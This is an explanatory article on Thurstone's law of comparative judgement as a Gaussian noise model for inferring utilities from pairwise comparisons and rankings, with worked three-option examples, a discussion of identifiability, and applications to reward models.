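# Thurstone's law of comparative judgement as a noise model for learning utilities from ranked human preferences

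## Noisy judgements and hidden utilities

Thurstone's law of comparative judgement is a statistical model of how people compare things. Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published it in 1927. The model assumes that a person attaches some value to each option, that this value shifts a little from one occasion to the next, and that the person orders the options by their values at the moment of judging. Researchers can't observe the values directly, but they can observe the orderings and, with enough of them, use the model to infer the values.

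A *utility* is a number for how much a person values an option. If one essay has utility 1 and another has utility 0.5, the person values the first more, by half a unit. A *ranking* orders options from best to worst; three options allow six complete rankings. A partial ranking leaves some of the order open, as when a voter names a top three out of ten candidates. A comparison of two options is the shortest kind of ranking.

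### Why compare instead of score

Judges use numerical scales differently, so averaging their ratings of each essay from 0 to 100 is a simple but flawed way to estimate its utility. Some judges are generous, others are strict, and the same judge can drift over an afternoon. Good options also crowd together at the top of the scale. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Benefits of Diversity* that ratings near the maximum no longer separate the best items, which is a problem for a recommender system that has to get the top one per cent right. Individual scores can also vary widely. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a study of the human judgements used to train AI systems, one annotator gave the same chatbot answer a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

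Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the two methods in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers (such as the age of someone in a photograph or the distance between two cities) or to see the same items in pairs and pick the one with the larger value. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so they could count errors the same way for both groups.

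The people who compared did better on all seven tasks. On city distances they were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for the people who gave numbers; on ages, 13% against 17%. They were also faster. Judging which paragraph had more spelling mistakes took a median of 144 seconds for the whole task, compared with 525 for counting the mistakes. Two of the tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, have no right answer, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed. The people who compared disagreed less, but only by 2 and 5 percentage points. These two tasks are the most similar to measuring utilities, so the large gaps on other tasks may slightly overstate the advantage of comparing for that purpose.

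In these experiments, people compared items more accurately than they scored them. Scores carry more information, since any two can be turned into a comparison, but that doesn't make them the better choice when they are less accurate. The number of judgements also matters, because a single comparison yields only a yes or a no. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers, then continuing with comparisons if the error in the comparisons is low enough.

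Comparing long texts or videos is tiring because the judge must keep two items in mind at once. Fageot and colleagues report that most published findings nonetheless favour comparisons over ratings. They also describe a setting where a mixture of the two works better than either one alone on the same budget. In this setting, the top items matter most and the researcher chooses comparisons to focus on them.

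### Answers that change

People may make fewer errors when they compare options, but they are still inconsistent. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) draws on a large body of work in psychology and economics in which people often choose differently when they face nearly the same choice again.

A person who judges the same set of pairs twice may repeat only about two thirds of their choices and still have a clear preference in every pair. Suppose they pick the option they favour 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their two choices then agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, compared with 50% if they chose by coin toss.

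*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* also warns against treating the noise as an afterthought, because the same theory of choice can yield opposite predictions under different assumptions about the randomness.

A person whose answers vary will eventually contradict themselves, for example by preferring the first of two essays today and the second next week. Thurstone used these contradictions as data for measurement instead of discarding them as mistakes.

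### Thurstone's discriminal process

Thurstone came to the problem as a teacher. Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, then consisted largely of lifting pairs of weights and saying which was heavier. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalls that he found it more interesting to ask students which of two offences was more serious. He used their answers to fill a table with the proportion of students who chose each option over each of the others. He then spent many months looking for a theory that would fit the whole table well enough to recover a few of the proportions if they were erased.

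*A Law of Comparative Judgment* presents the theory, using handwriting as one of its main examples. Thurstone used the term *discriminal process* for the inner response by which a person looking at a specimen of handwriting registers it as more or less excellent. He deliberately left open whether this process was mental, neural or chemical, because the theory requires only that it fluctuate. The same specimen looks slightly better on one occasion and slightly worse on another. The most common response marks the specimen's place on the scale of excellence.

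When a person compares two specimens, each produces a response, and the person picks the specimen with the larger response. This is usually the one higher on the scale. Sometimes, though, the better specimen produces an unusually low response and the weaker one an unusually high response, so the person picks the weaker one. Thurstone adds in *Psychophysical Analysis* that the person may do this with complete confidence. Such reversals are common when two specimens are close together on the scale and become rare as the distance between them grows.

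The same account covers lifted weights, with two differences. A weight has a physical scale in grams to set beside the psychological one, whereas excellence of handwriting has none; the theory never uses the physical scale, so it applies to both. Weights are also easier to judge alike. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* Thurstone mentions that careful experimenters used cylinders of identical appearance and even kept them at the same temperature, so that nothing except heaviness could sway the judge. Handwriting offers no such control, and some specimens will divide opinion more than others. (Thurstone set out five cases of the law, which differ mainly in how freely they let the fluctuations vary.)

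An option's place on the scale is now called its utility. The response to it on one occasion is its *noisy utility*, which is the utility plus a random disturbance. For example, a utility of 1 and a disturbance of −0.3 give a noisy utility of 0.7. A *random utility model* is any model in which people order options by their noisy utilities, so an option at 0.7 ranks ahead of one at 0.4. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) likewise adds noise to every utility and then sorts the results. Such models differ in the kind of noise they assume, and *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) gives Thurstone's model as the standard example of Gaussian noise.

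Gaussian noise follows a *normal distribution*, the symmetric bell curve in which about 68% of values fall within one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the mean. The *normal cumulative distribution function* gives the share of values at or below a chosen point. It is 0.5 at the mean and about 0.84 one standard deviation above it.

Thurstone gave two accounts of why inner responses should be normally distributed, and they are somewhat at odds. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* he defined the scale as the spacing of the specimens that makes the responses normal, so normality is not an assumption for a single judge. In *Psychophysical Analysis* he treated normality as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, and he reported that it held reasonably well for most of the stimuli he had tried but failed for some. The definition is less circular than it sounds, because although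 stretching the scale can always make one specimen's responses normal, the same stretching must also work for every other specimen, and it may not.

Shah and colleagues take their experiments on scoring as a sign that people do not compare two items by first scoring each and then checking which score is higher. This raises a different doubt about Thurstone's account, in which the judge seems to do roughly that. But the inner responses in his account are not numbers that a person can read off and report. Putting a number on an impression may well add error, and a person who only compares skips that step. On this reading, the experiments are evidence against using scores as data but not against the inner values.

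### From weights to values

Because the theory needs no physical scale, Thurstone could apply it to moral opinion. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* he listed nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, formed all 171 possible pairs, and asked 266 students to underline the more serious offence in each pair. To explain the principle, he invented a case in which 90% of judges call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55% call B worse than C. A and B must then lie much further apart in seriousness than B and C do.

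An ordering can yield distances because judges disagree. If every judge always answered by the true order, the result would be 100% for both pairs, and nobody could tell a wide gap from a narrow one. The size of a gap is inferred from the disagreement, so the noise has to be modelled with some care.

The students' answers were not fully consistent. In the direct vote, 56% called homicide more serious than rape, but rape ranked as the most serious offence when Thurstone placed each offence using its comparisons with all the others. He suspected that the data were unreliable for that pair. He also acknowledged that his argument had a weakness, because the theory describes one person who judges many times and he had 266 people who each judged once. He therefore had to use the spread of opinion between people in place of the fluctuation within one person, and the two may differ.

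A ranking gives the same kind of answer as underlining 171 pairs, with less work. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, Thurstone noted that a person who puts four stimuli in the order B, D, A, C has in effect made six comparisons: B over D, B over A, B over C, D over A, D over C and A over C. He tried this on an experiment in which 370 people had each ranked twenty specimens of handwriting. Comparing every pair directly would have taken each person 190 judgements.

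Thurstone's model is still in use. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) describes it as a classical foundation for the statistics of ranking, and researchers apply related models to ethical judgements, product recommendations and, on a large scale, the training of AI systems. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to behave as the person prefers. Chatbot developers now do much the same with pairs of answers, using the comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores new answers. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's but assumes a different kind of noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a Gaussian version that follows Thurstone.

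### Three options with known utilities

Suppose three options, A, B and C, such as essays or holiday destinations, have true utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. C's utility of 0 is a reference point and does not mean that C is worthless. Each time someone judges the options, independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is added to each utility. The true utilities are unknown in practice, but we fix them here so that we can compare estimates with the true values.

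One occasion might go like this:

| Option | Utility | Noise | Noisy utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | +0.6 | 1.1 |
| C | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

B has the largest noisy utility, followed by A and then C, so the person gives the ranking B, A, C. The researcher sees only this ranking, so they cannot know that B led A by 0.4, that A led C by 1.1, or that B came first by luck.

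On the next occasion the noise might be +0.2 for A, −0.5 for B and +0.4 for C. The noisy utilities are then 1.2, 0 and 0.4, and the ranking is A, C, B. The two rankings conflict on two of the three pairs, although the underlying utilities are the same. Such conflicts are not unusual when the noise is this large relative to the gaps between utilities. By the normal cumulative distribution function, even A, the best option, has a noisy utility below 0 on about 16% of occasions.

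We can estimate utilities from rankings by comparing how probable the observed data would be under different guesses. This probability, as a function of the unknown utilities, is called the *likelihood*. Suppose the person compares A with B ten times and picks A seven times. If the two utilities were equal, the person would pick A 50% of the time, and that particular sequence of ten answers would have a likelihood of about 0.0010. If A's utility were higher by 0.74, the person would pick A 70% of the time, and the likelihood would rise to 0.0022. With a gap of 1.81, the person would pick A 90% of the time, and the likelihood would fall to 0.0005.

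*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the utilities that make the observed data most probable. Here that gives a gap of 0.74, nearly 50% above the true gap of 0.5. If A had been chosen in six of the ten comparisons instead of seven, the estimate would have been about 0.36.

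## Setting the variances, correlations and units of the noise

The estimate of 0.74 for the gap between A and B assumed independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Other settings would give a different gap from the same ten comparisons. The formula for the probability that one option beats another shows how each setting affects the estimate.

### The probability that one option beats another

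Two options have utilities u₁ and u₂, and their noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The correlation r between the noise terms lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. The person picks option 1 whenever its noisy utility is larger, so the probability of picking it is the probability that its noisy utility minus option 2's is above zero.

If the noise is Gaussian, so is this difference. Its mean is u₁ − u₂, because the disturbances average out to zero. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is

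s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂

Subtracting one noisy utility from another adds their variances, because noise in either one can raise or lower the difference. A positive correlation between the noise terms lowers the total variance, because noise shared by both utilities cancels out.

A normal quantity is above zero with a probability that depends only on how many standard deviations its mean lies above zero. Writing Φ for the normal cumulative distribution function gives

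P(1 beats 2) = Φ( (u₁ − u₂) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂) )

Statisticians call a model of this form *probit*. In the running example, both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation r is 0, so the denominator is √2. The means of A and B differ by 0.5, so A beats B with probability Φ(0.5/√2) = Φ(0.354) = 0.638. B beats C with the same probability because the gap is the same. The means of A and C differ by 1, so A beats C with probability Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.707) = 0.760.

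Thurstone wrote the law in reverse, to calculate the gap from an observed proportion. He looked up the number of standard deviations matching the proportion and multiplied it by the square root. A proportion of 0.638 gives 0.354 standard deviations, and 0.354 × 1.414 recovers the gap of 0.5. The law counts every positive difference, however small, as a preference for option 1. Thurstone doubted that this was exactly right for very small differences, but thought the error minor.

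### Thurstone's five cases

The full formula has too many unknowns to be usable. With *n* options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with one observed proportion. If every pair also had its own correlation, there would be as many correlations as proportions, so the proportions could not also determine the utilities. Thurstone therefore set out five cases, most of which simplify the equations by making stronger assumptions.

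| Case | What it assumes | Unknowns | Fewest options |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person judges each pair many times; all pairs share one correlation | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| II | As Case I, but many people judge each pair once | 2n − 1 | 5 |
| III | The correlation is zero | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| IV | In addition, the standard deviations are similar | 2n − 2 | 4 |
| V | In addition, the standard deviations are equal | n − 1 | 2 |

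Case I has *n* utilities, *n* standard deviations and one correlation. Using one utility as the zero point and one standard deviation as the unit leaves 2*n* − 1 unknowns. Four options give six proportions, too few to determine seven unknowns. Five options give ten proportions for nine unknowns.

Even with enough equations, the standard deviations can't always be determined. If all the utilities are equal, every proportion is 50% whatever the standard deviations are, however many pairs are compared.

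Case III sets the correlation to zero, but Thurstone named two effects that could make it nonzero. When comparing two specimens of handwriting, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both, which makes the correlation positive. An unusually fine specimen can also make the other look worse, which makes the correlation negative. Thurstone expected this contrast effect to be slight for complex things such as handwriting and stronger for weights and shades of grey.

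If a researcher observes a preference proportion of 0.638 and assumes no correlation, the estimated gap is 0.5. With a true correlation of 0.5 the gap would be only 0.35, and with −0.5 it would be 0.61. Correlation also changes the preference predicted from a known gap. If two beach holidays were half a unit apart and had a correlation of 0.8 because the same moods favour both, people would choose the better one 79% of the time, compared with 64% if there were no correlation.

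Case IV uses an approximation to make hand calculation easier. When two standard deviations are similar, √(s₁² + s₂²) is close to 0.707 × (s₁ + s₂), and the equations become linear in the unknown standard deviations. The approximation is only about 2% too low when one standard deviation is 1.5 times the other. Thurstone expected this case to be the most useful in future work, but computers have since made the approximation unnecessary.

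Most people now use "Thurstone's model" to mean Case V. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) defines the probability of preferring one option to another as the normal cumulative distribution function of the difference in their utilities. Measured in standard deviations of a single option's noise, the gap in utility is 1.414 times the number of standard deviations that matches the observed proportion. Three options give three proportions but only two unknown gaps, so the model can be checked by testing whether the gap from A to C equals the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C.

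Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", and said that nobody should assume equal standard deviations without testing them. In his example, three specimens of handwriting are increasingly hard to judge, and the noise on each has a standard deviation 1.5 times that of the one before. The second specimen lies one unit above the first, and the third lies 1.5 units above the second. The formula gives 71% for the second over the first and also 71% for the third over the second, because the noise grows in proportion to the gap. A researcher using Case V would conclude that the two gaps are equal, although the second is 50% larger.

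### One judge or many

Cases I and II use the same equation, but in Case II the noise includes differences between people as well as each person's changes of mind.

If the two sources are independent, their variances add. Suppose each person's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, and people's settled utilities for an option spread around the group average with a standard deviation of 0.8. The total variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, as in the running example. A group whose settled utilities differ with a standard deviation of 1, but whose members have no noise of their own, would produce the same proportions. So would a group with identical settled utilities whose members each have noise with a standard deviation of 1. To tell these groups apart, a researcher needs several judgements from each person, such as repeated answers to the same question.

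Many studies don't separate differences between people from each person's own inconsistency. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), which measures where people prefer a place's name to appear around its point on a map, uses Case V with a single normal distribution for both sources. That is reasonable if the aim is to estimate the group's average preference, but the resulting standard deviation describes the group as a whole and doesn't measure how inconsistent a typical reader is.

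Thurstone defined the scale for a single observer so that the noise is normal, but for a group, normality is an assumption that could be false. He thought this assumption safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting, and he made an exception for any group "split in some curious way with prejudices" about features of the specimen.

A split of this kind can badly distort the estimated utilities. Suppose that B in the running example is worth 3 to half the judges and −2 to the other half, while A and C are worth 1 and 0 to everyone. B's average utility is still 0.5. Overall, A beats B 53% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time, and A beats C 76% of the time. Case V converts these percentages into utility gaps of 0.11, 0.11 and 1, which cannot all be right, since the first two should add up to the third. Giving B a larger variance only partly helps, because even with the correct total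 variance of 7.25 for B, a Gaussian model predicts that A beats B 57% of the time rather than 53%.

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone asked 239 students at the University of Chicago which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 groups, and applied Case V. The fitted proportions differed from the observed ones by 0.03 on average. The average error was largest for Jews, at 0.06. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the rest, so Thurstone suspected that opinion of Jews had two peaks, or at least a wider spread than opinion of other groups. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would violate the assumptions of Case V.

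*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies how to serve users with different preferences. Each type of user has its own average utilities and variances, and the probit formula holds within each type. The whole population's preference probability is an average over the types, so it need not have the probit form. Models that represent such groups separately are part of the problem of pooling people's rankings.

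### What comparisons cannot reveal

Researchers cannot determine some features of the utilities and the noise from any number of comparisons. The simplest is the zero point, because adding 10 to every utility leaves the differences between utilities unchanged, and so the probabilities too. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical answers when one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. For the same reason, researchers cannot put two separate studies of drinks on the same scale unless the studies have at least one drink in common. Researchers usually set one option's utility to zero, as the running example does with C, or make the utilities sum to zero, which would turn 1, 0.5 and 0 into 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

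The unit is equally arbitrary, because doubling all the utilities and standard deviations leaves the ratio in the probit formula unchanged. *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone's companion paper of 1927, proposes the standard deviation of the noise on one chosen option as the natural unit. In Case V, any option gives the same unit, since all the standard deviations are equal.

Two conventions for the unit of noise are in use and are easily confused. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which measures the preferences of language models, sets the standard deviation of each option's noise to 1. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) instead sets the standard deviation of the noise on the difference between two options to 1. A 64% preference corresponds to a utility gap of 0.5 under the first convention and 0.35 under the second.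 Cattelan uses the second for a survey of 303 students in Vienna who compared universities for a semester abroad. With Stockholm's utility set to zero, London's estimated utility is 0.982 and Paris's is 0.561, so the probability that a student prefers London to Paris is Φ(0.421), or 0.66. In the units of the running example, the gap between London and Paris would be 0.60 and the probability would be unchanged.

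Because the unit comes from the noise, a judge with less noise seems to have stronger preferences. Thurstone suggested that practice reduces a person's noise without moving the options on the scale. If practice halved the noise in the running example, A would beat B 76% of the time, and a researcher who kept the standard deviation at 1 would report that the gap had grown from 0.5 to 1. The same error can occur when comparing two people or two groups. Thurstone proposed treating a narrow range of utilities as a sign that a group was tolerant of other nationalities, but a group whose members disagreed more would also produce a narrow range.

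Correlations are harder to identify. Suppose three options have independent noise with variance 1, and the judge's mood then adds the same random amount, also with variance 1, to all three on each occasion. Each option's noise now has variance 2, and any two options have a correlation of 0.5. The mood cancels out of every difference, so the choices and rankings are unchanged. If every option has variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the difference between two options has variance 2s²(1 − r). The correlation only rescales the noise, and comparisons cannot separate it from the unit. So in Case I, which has a single correlation, no number of options is enough to identify that correlation if the standard deviations happen to be equal.

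The mood could also be related to the noise on particular options, which makes Case V harder to recognise. Cattelan gives an example with three options. In one version the noise is independent and every variance is 1. In the other the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and the covariances (each the correlation times the two standard deviations) are 0.125 for the first and second options, 0 for the first and third, and 0.375 for the second and third. The difference between any two options has variance 2 in both versions, even though the second looks nothing like Case V. For the first two options in the second version, the calculation is 0.75 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.125 = 2. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, makes the same point about ranking data.

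A good fit for Case V is therefore not evidence that the noise is independent. In *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005) had 57 Spanish psychology students rank four career areas, and Case V fit the rankings as well as the more complicated models did. They then constructed a set of correlated utilities, with variances from 1.6 to 3.2, that fit equally well, so they could conclude only that the rankings were consistent with independent preferences.

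A bad fit is more informative than a good one. When 294 students compared seven small cars in pairs, Case III, which assumes independent utilities, could not account for their answers even with a free variance for each car, but a model with correlations could.

Anyone fitting the model has to fix some parameters by convention. In Case V these are one utility and the common standard deviation, and in Case III they are one utility and one standard deviation. With unrestricted correlations, n + 2 parameters need fixing. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt set the last option's utility to 0, its covariances with the other options to 0, and the variances of the first and last options to 1. The estimated covariances then have meaning only relative to the ones fixed at 0. For instance, the positive covariance estimated between the Citroën AX and the Peugeot 106 means that preferences for those two cars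 are more positively associated than preferences for the Citroën AX and the Volkswagen Polo.

These conventions also keep the computation stable. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fit variances and correlations to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They found that if the unit was left free, the estimates could shrink towards zero together and destabilise the fitting. They make the scores average zero and fix the total variance left after removing whatever is common to all chatbots. They also build the correlations from a few shared factors, because with unrestricted correlations a narrow win could always be explained by either a small gap in scores or a noisy pair.

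### Unequal noise among three or more options

When two options have equal utility, each wins half the time, even if one has noisier utility than the other. But *Leading the Field* (Evans, Rivest and Stark, 2018) proves that when three or more options have the same mean and independent Gaussian noise, the more variable an option is, the more likely it is to come first.

To come first, an option has to beat the best of its rivals, and the best of several rivals is usually above average. An option with a wide spread gets that high more often. It also falls very low more often, but when only first place counts, coming last is no worse than coming a narrow second. Evans and colleagues prove that a wider spread helps by showing that the derivative of an option's chance of coming first with respect to its own standard deviation is always positive. They started from the puzzle that small schools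 are over-represented among those with the best average test scores and also among those with the worst. This happens because an average over few pupils varies more.

For three options they give the exact probability that the first one wins:

(1/2π) · arccos( −s₁² / √((s₁² + s₂²)(s₁² + s₃²)) )

If the standard deviations are 2, 1 and 1, the noisy option comes first 39.8% of the time and each of the others 30.1%. The noisy option also comes last 39.8% of the time, and second only 20.4%. As its noise grows without limit, its chance of coming first approaches 50%.

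An option with noisier utility can come first more often than one with higher utility. In the running example, with equal noise, A comes first 55% of the time, B 30% and C 15%. If the standard deviation of C's noise rises to 3 and nothing else changes, these become 43%, 24% and 33%. C now comes first more often than B, although B has the higher utility and still wins 56% of their direct comparisons. A researcher who recorded only first choices and assumed equal noise would rank C above B.

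This holds even if nobody misjudges C. C might be a film that some people love and others can't stand, or an essay in an unfamiliar style. Thurstone mentions handwriting in German script, which some judges might mark up or down for reasons unrelated to its quality. He expected nearly equal noise for lifted weights, but not for English compositions or oriental rugs.

Separate variances are most useful when the options differ in kind or divide opinion, and when people choose from sets of three or more. They take more data to estimate, because the model has almost twice as many parameters. Comparisons between options of nearly equal utility barely help to estimate the variances, because each option wins about half the time however large the noise is. Rankings of three or more options do help, because a noisy option tends to come first or last.

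Researchers with similar data have set the variances differently. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and estimated both a mean and a variance for each outcome, which is Case III. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* borrowed that setup for 500 items but fixed every standard deviation at 1. With 12,500 comparisons, or about 50 per item, the simpler model is easy to defend, though any item on which the answers varied more will be slightly misplaced.

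How much the choice matters depends on which ranks are of interest. Ameli and colleagues fitted thirty models to about 1.4 million votes on 129 chatbots, using a logistic curve in place of the normal one. The rankings all agreed closely, and the top places hardly moved. The main remaining difference was between models that included variances and correlations and models that did not, with the lower-ranked chatbots moving most. Someone who only wants to know the best chatbot could use equal variances here, but someone choosing among mid-ranked chatbots should fit both versions and see which positions change.

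## Writing the probability of a ranking

The probit formula gives the probability that one option beats another. A ranking of three options contains three such pairwise results, which are not independent because each option appears in two of them. The probability of the ranking therefore depends on the joint distribution of all three noisy utilities. The formulas are shortest under Case V, where every option's noise has the same standard deviation, s.

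### From the definition to an integral

In a random utility model, the probability of the ranking ABC is the probability that A's noisy utility is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) starts from this definition, which works for any kind of noise.

Anyone computing such a probability should first check how the data file records rankings. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, distinguishes a list of ranks from a list of options in order. If the options are A, B and C, the ranks 2, 3, 1 mean that A came second, B third and C first, so the order is CAB. A program that treats the same numbers as a list of options in order would produce BCA. With three options, this mistake swaps CAB and BCA but leaves the other four orders unchanged, so it is easy to miss.

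Let φ be the height of the normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a, b and c be the noisy utilities of the three options. In the running example, the probability of ABC is the integral of the three curves over every combination in which a is larger than b and b is larger than c:

P(ABC) = ∫ ∫ ∫ φ(a − 1) · φ(b − 0.5) · φ(c) da db dc

Here a runs from b to infinity, b runs from c to infinity, and c runs over the whole real line. The integrals are nested because each option's range starts at the noisy utility of the option ranked just below it. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, write the general case the same way, with one integral per option.

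With three options, it helps to fix the noisy utility of the middle one. If B's noisy utility is b, the order ABC requires A's to be above b, which has probability Φ(1 − b), and C's to be below b, which has probability Φ(b). These two events are independent once b is fixed, so we can multiply their probabilities.

| B's noisy utility | A lands higher | C lands lower | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.933 | 0.309 | 0.288 |
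| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.478 |
| 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.933 | 0.288 |

Averaging the last column over all possible values of B, weighted by how likely each one is, gives a probability of 0.337 for the order ABC. This order is most likely when B's draw is near its utility, because A is less likely to exceed a high draw for B and C is less likely to fall below a low one.

### Adjacent differences

The order ABC holds when a − b and b − c are both positive, which implies that a − c is positive too. A ranking of k options determines the order of k(k − 1)/2 pairs, but k − 1 inequalities between adjacent options are enough to describe it. For example, each ranking of Thurstone's twenty handwriting specimens determined the order of 190 pairs but needs only 19 inequalities.

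Number the options from 1 to k in the order of the ranking, and let D₁ be the noisy utility of option 1 minus that of option 2, D₂ that of option 2 minus that of option 3, and so on. Then

P(ranking) = P(D₁ > 0, D₂ > 0, …, Dₖ₋₁ > 0)

If the noise is Gaussian, the differences are jointly Gaussian, so their means, variances and covariances describe them completely. The mean of each difference is the gap between the two utilities, and its variance is 2s², as in the probit formula. An unusually high draw for option 2 lowers D₁ and raises D₂, so they have a covariance of −s² and a correlation of −½. D₁ and D₃ have no option in common, so their covariance is zero. If the options had unequal variances, the variance of each difference would be the sum of its two options' variances, and the covariance of two neighbouring differences would be minus the variance of the option they share.

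Johnson and Kuhn (2013), in *Bayesian Thurstonian models for ranking data using JAGS*, instead subtract the last option on the list from each of the others. For ABC, the condition becomes a − c > b − c > 0. Both differences subtract c, so their correlation is +½ instead of −½, but the probability is the same. Their version has the advantage of using the same differences for every ranking, with only the condition changing. Either way, the probability is an integral in k − 1 dimensions with no closed formula, so fitting the model requires numerical methods or simulation.

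For the running example the six orders come out as follows.

| Order | Mean of first difference | Mean of second difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.337 |
| ACB | 1 | −0.5 | 0.212 |
| BAC | −0.5 | 1 | 0.212 |
| BCA | 0.5 | −1 | 0.089 |
| CAB | −1 | 0.5 | 0.089 |
| CBA | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.061 |

The true order is the most common, but it appears only about a third of the time. ACB and BAC are equally likely because the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. If the utilities were 1, 0.9 and 0 instead, people would swap A and B far more often than B and C.

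Checking that the six probabilities sum to one and reproduce the pairwise probabilities will catch most programming errors. A comes before B in ABC, ACB and CAB, and 0.337 + 0.212 + 0.089 = 0.638, matching the probit formula. B comes before C in ABC, BAC and BCA, whose probabilities also add up to 0.638. For A and C, the rounded figures add up to 0.761, and the exact value is 0.760. The agreement holds in general because, as *Envious Explore and Exploit* (2025) notes, whether one option ranks above another depends only on their own two draws. Adding a fourth option would therefore leave the probability that A ranks above B at 0.638.

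### Why the pairwise probabilities do not multiply

Multiplying the pairwise probabilities gives the wrong probability for a ranking, even though each one is correct. This is the most common error in writing this likelihood. The ranking ABC means that A beats B and B beats C, but multiplying those two probabilities gives 0.638 × 0.638 = 0.407, which is too high. Including A's win over C as well gives 0.407 × 0.760 = 0.310, which is too low.

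If three items have equal utilities, each of the six possible orders must have probability 1/6. Multiplying two pairwise probabilities gives 1/4 instead, and multiplying all three gives 1/8. Neither product can be the probability of an order, because the six values would sum to 1.5 with two pairs and 0.75 with three.

The two-pair product is too high because both results depend on B's noise. B is more likely to lose to A when its draw is low and more likely to beat C when its draw is high, so the two results occur together less often than they would if they were independent. Multiplying by 0.760 introduces a second error, in the opposite direction. If A beats B and B beats C, A is certain to beat C, so the factor should be 1.

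Multiplying just two pairwise probabilities can also give too low a result, as in the case Benavoli and Azzimonti use, where one option beats two others. In the running example, A comes first with probability 0.337 + 0.212 = 0.549, but the product of its two pairwise probabilities is 0.638 × 0.760 = 0.485. The product is smaller because it ignores that a high draw for A helps it in both comparisons. When all utilities are equal, the probability that two Gaussian differences are both positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, where r is their correlation. This gives 1/6 for a complete order of three options, where r = −½, and 1/3 for one option coming first among three, where r = ½.

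Multiplying the pairwise probabilities is correct when the comparisons share no options and the noise is independent. If a person reports only that they prefer A to B and C to D, the probability of both preferences is the product of the two probit terms.

### One draw per ranking or one per question

The figure of 0.310 applies to three separate comparisons rather than a single ranking. Suppose a researcher asks about A and B, then B and C, then A and C, at separate times. If the noise is drawn afresh each time, the three answers are independent, and 0.310 is the probability that they favour A over B, B over C, and A over C.

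Fresh noise also allows cycles. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because each item gets a new draw in each question. In the running example this cycle has probability 0.638 × 0.638 × 0.240 = 0.098, and the reverse cycle has probability 0.100, so about one person in five gives cyclic answers. With equal utilities, one person in four does. A ranking can't contain a cycle, because it comes from sorting a single set of numbers.

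Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) state the usual convention in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* that a person forms a new noisy score for an option each time they compare it with others. Each option's score is drawn once per ranking, used for all its comparisons within that ranking, and drawn again for each new ranking or separate pairwise question.

Marden describes a model, going back to Bernard Babington Smith, that builds a ranking directly from pairwise results. A judge makes every pairwise comparison independently and, if the answers form a cycle, discards them all and starts again. In the running example, 80.3% of attempts have no cycle, so ABC has probability 0.310/0.803 = 0.386, compared with 0.337 in Thurstone's model. Discarding the cycles also changes the pairwise probabilities. A is above B in 67% of the finished rankings, although a judge comparing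 the two once would choose A 64% of the time. Marden warns readers not to confuse these two probabilities.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet's model assumes that there is a true ranking and that each voter orders every pair correctly with the same probability. Azari Soufiani and colleagues object that this model allows cycles and ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another. The second objection also applies to the best-known form of the Mallows model, where a ranking's probability depends only on how many pairs it reverses from a central order. If that order is ABC, then ACB and BAC always have the same probability, however small the gap between A and B. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* points out that Thurstone's model adds noise to the values behind the ranking, whereas the Mallows model adds it to the ranking itself.

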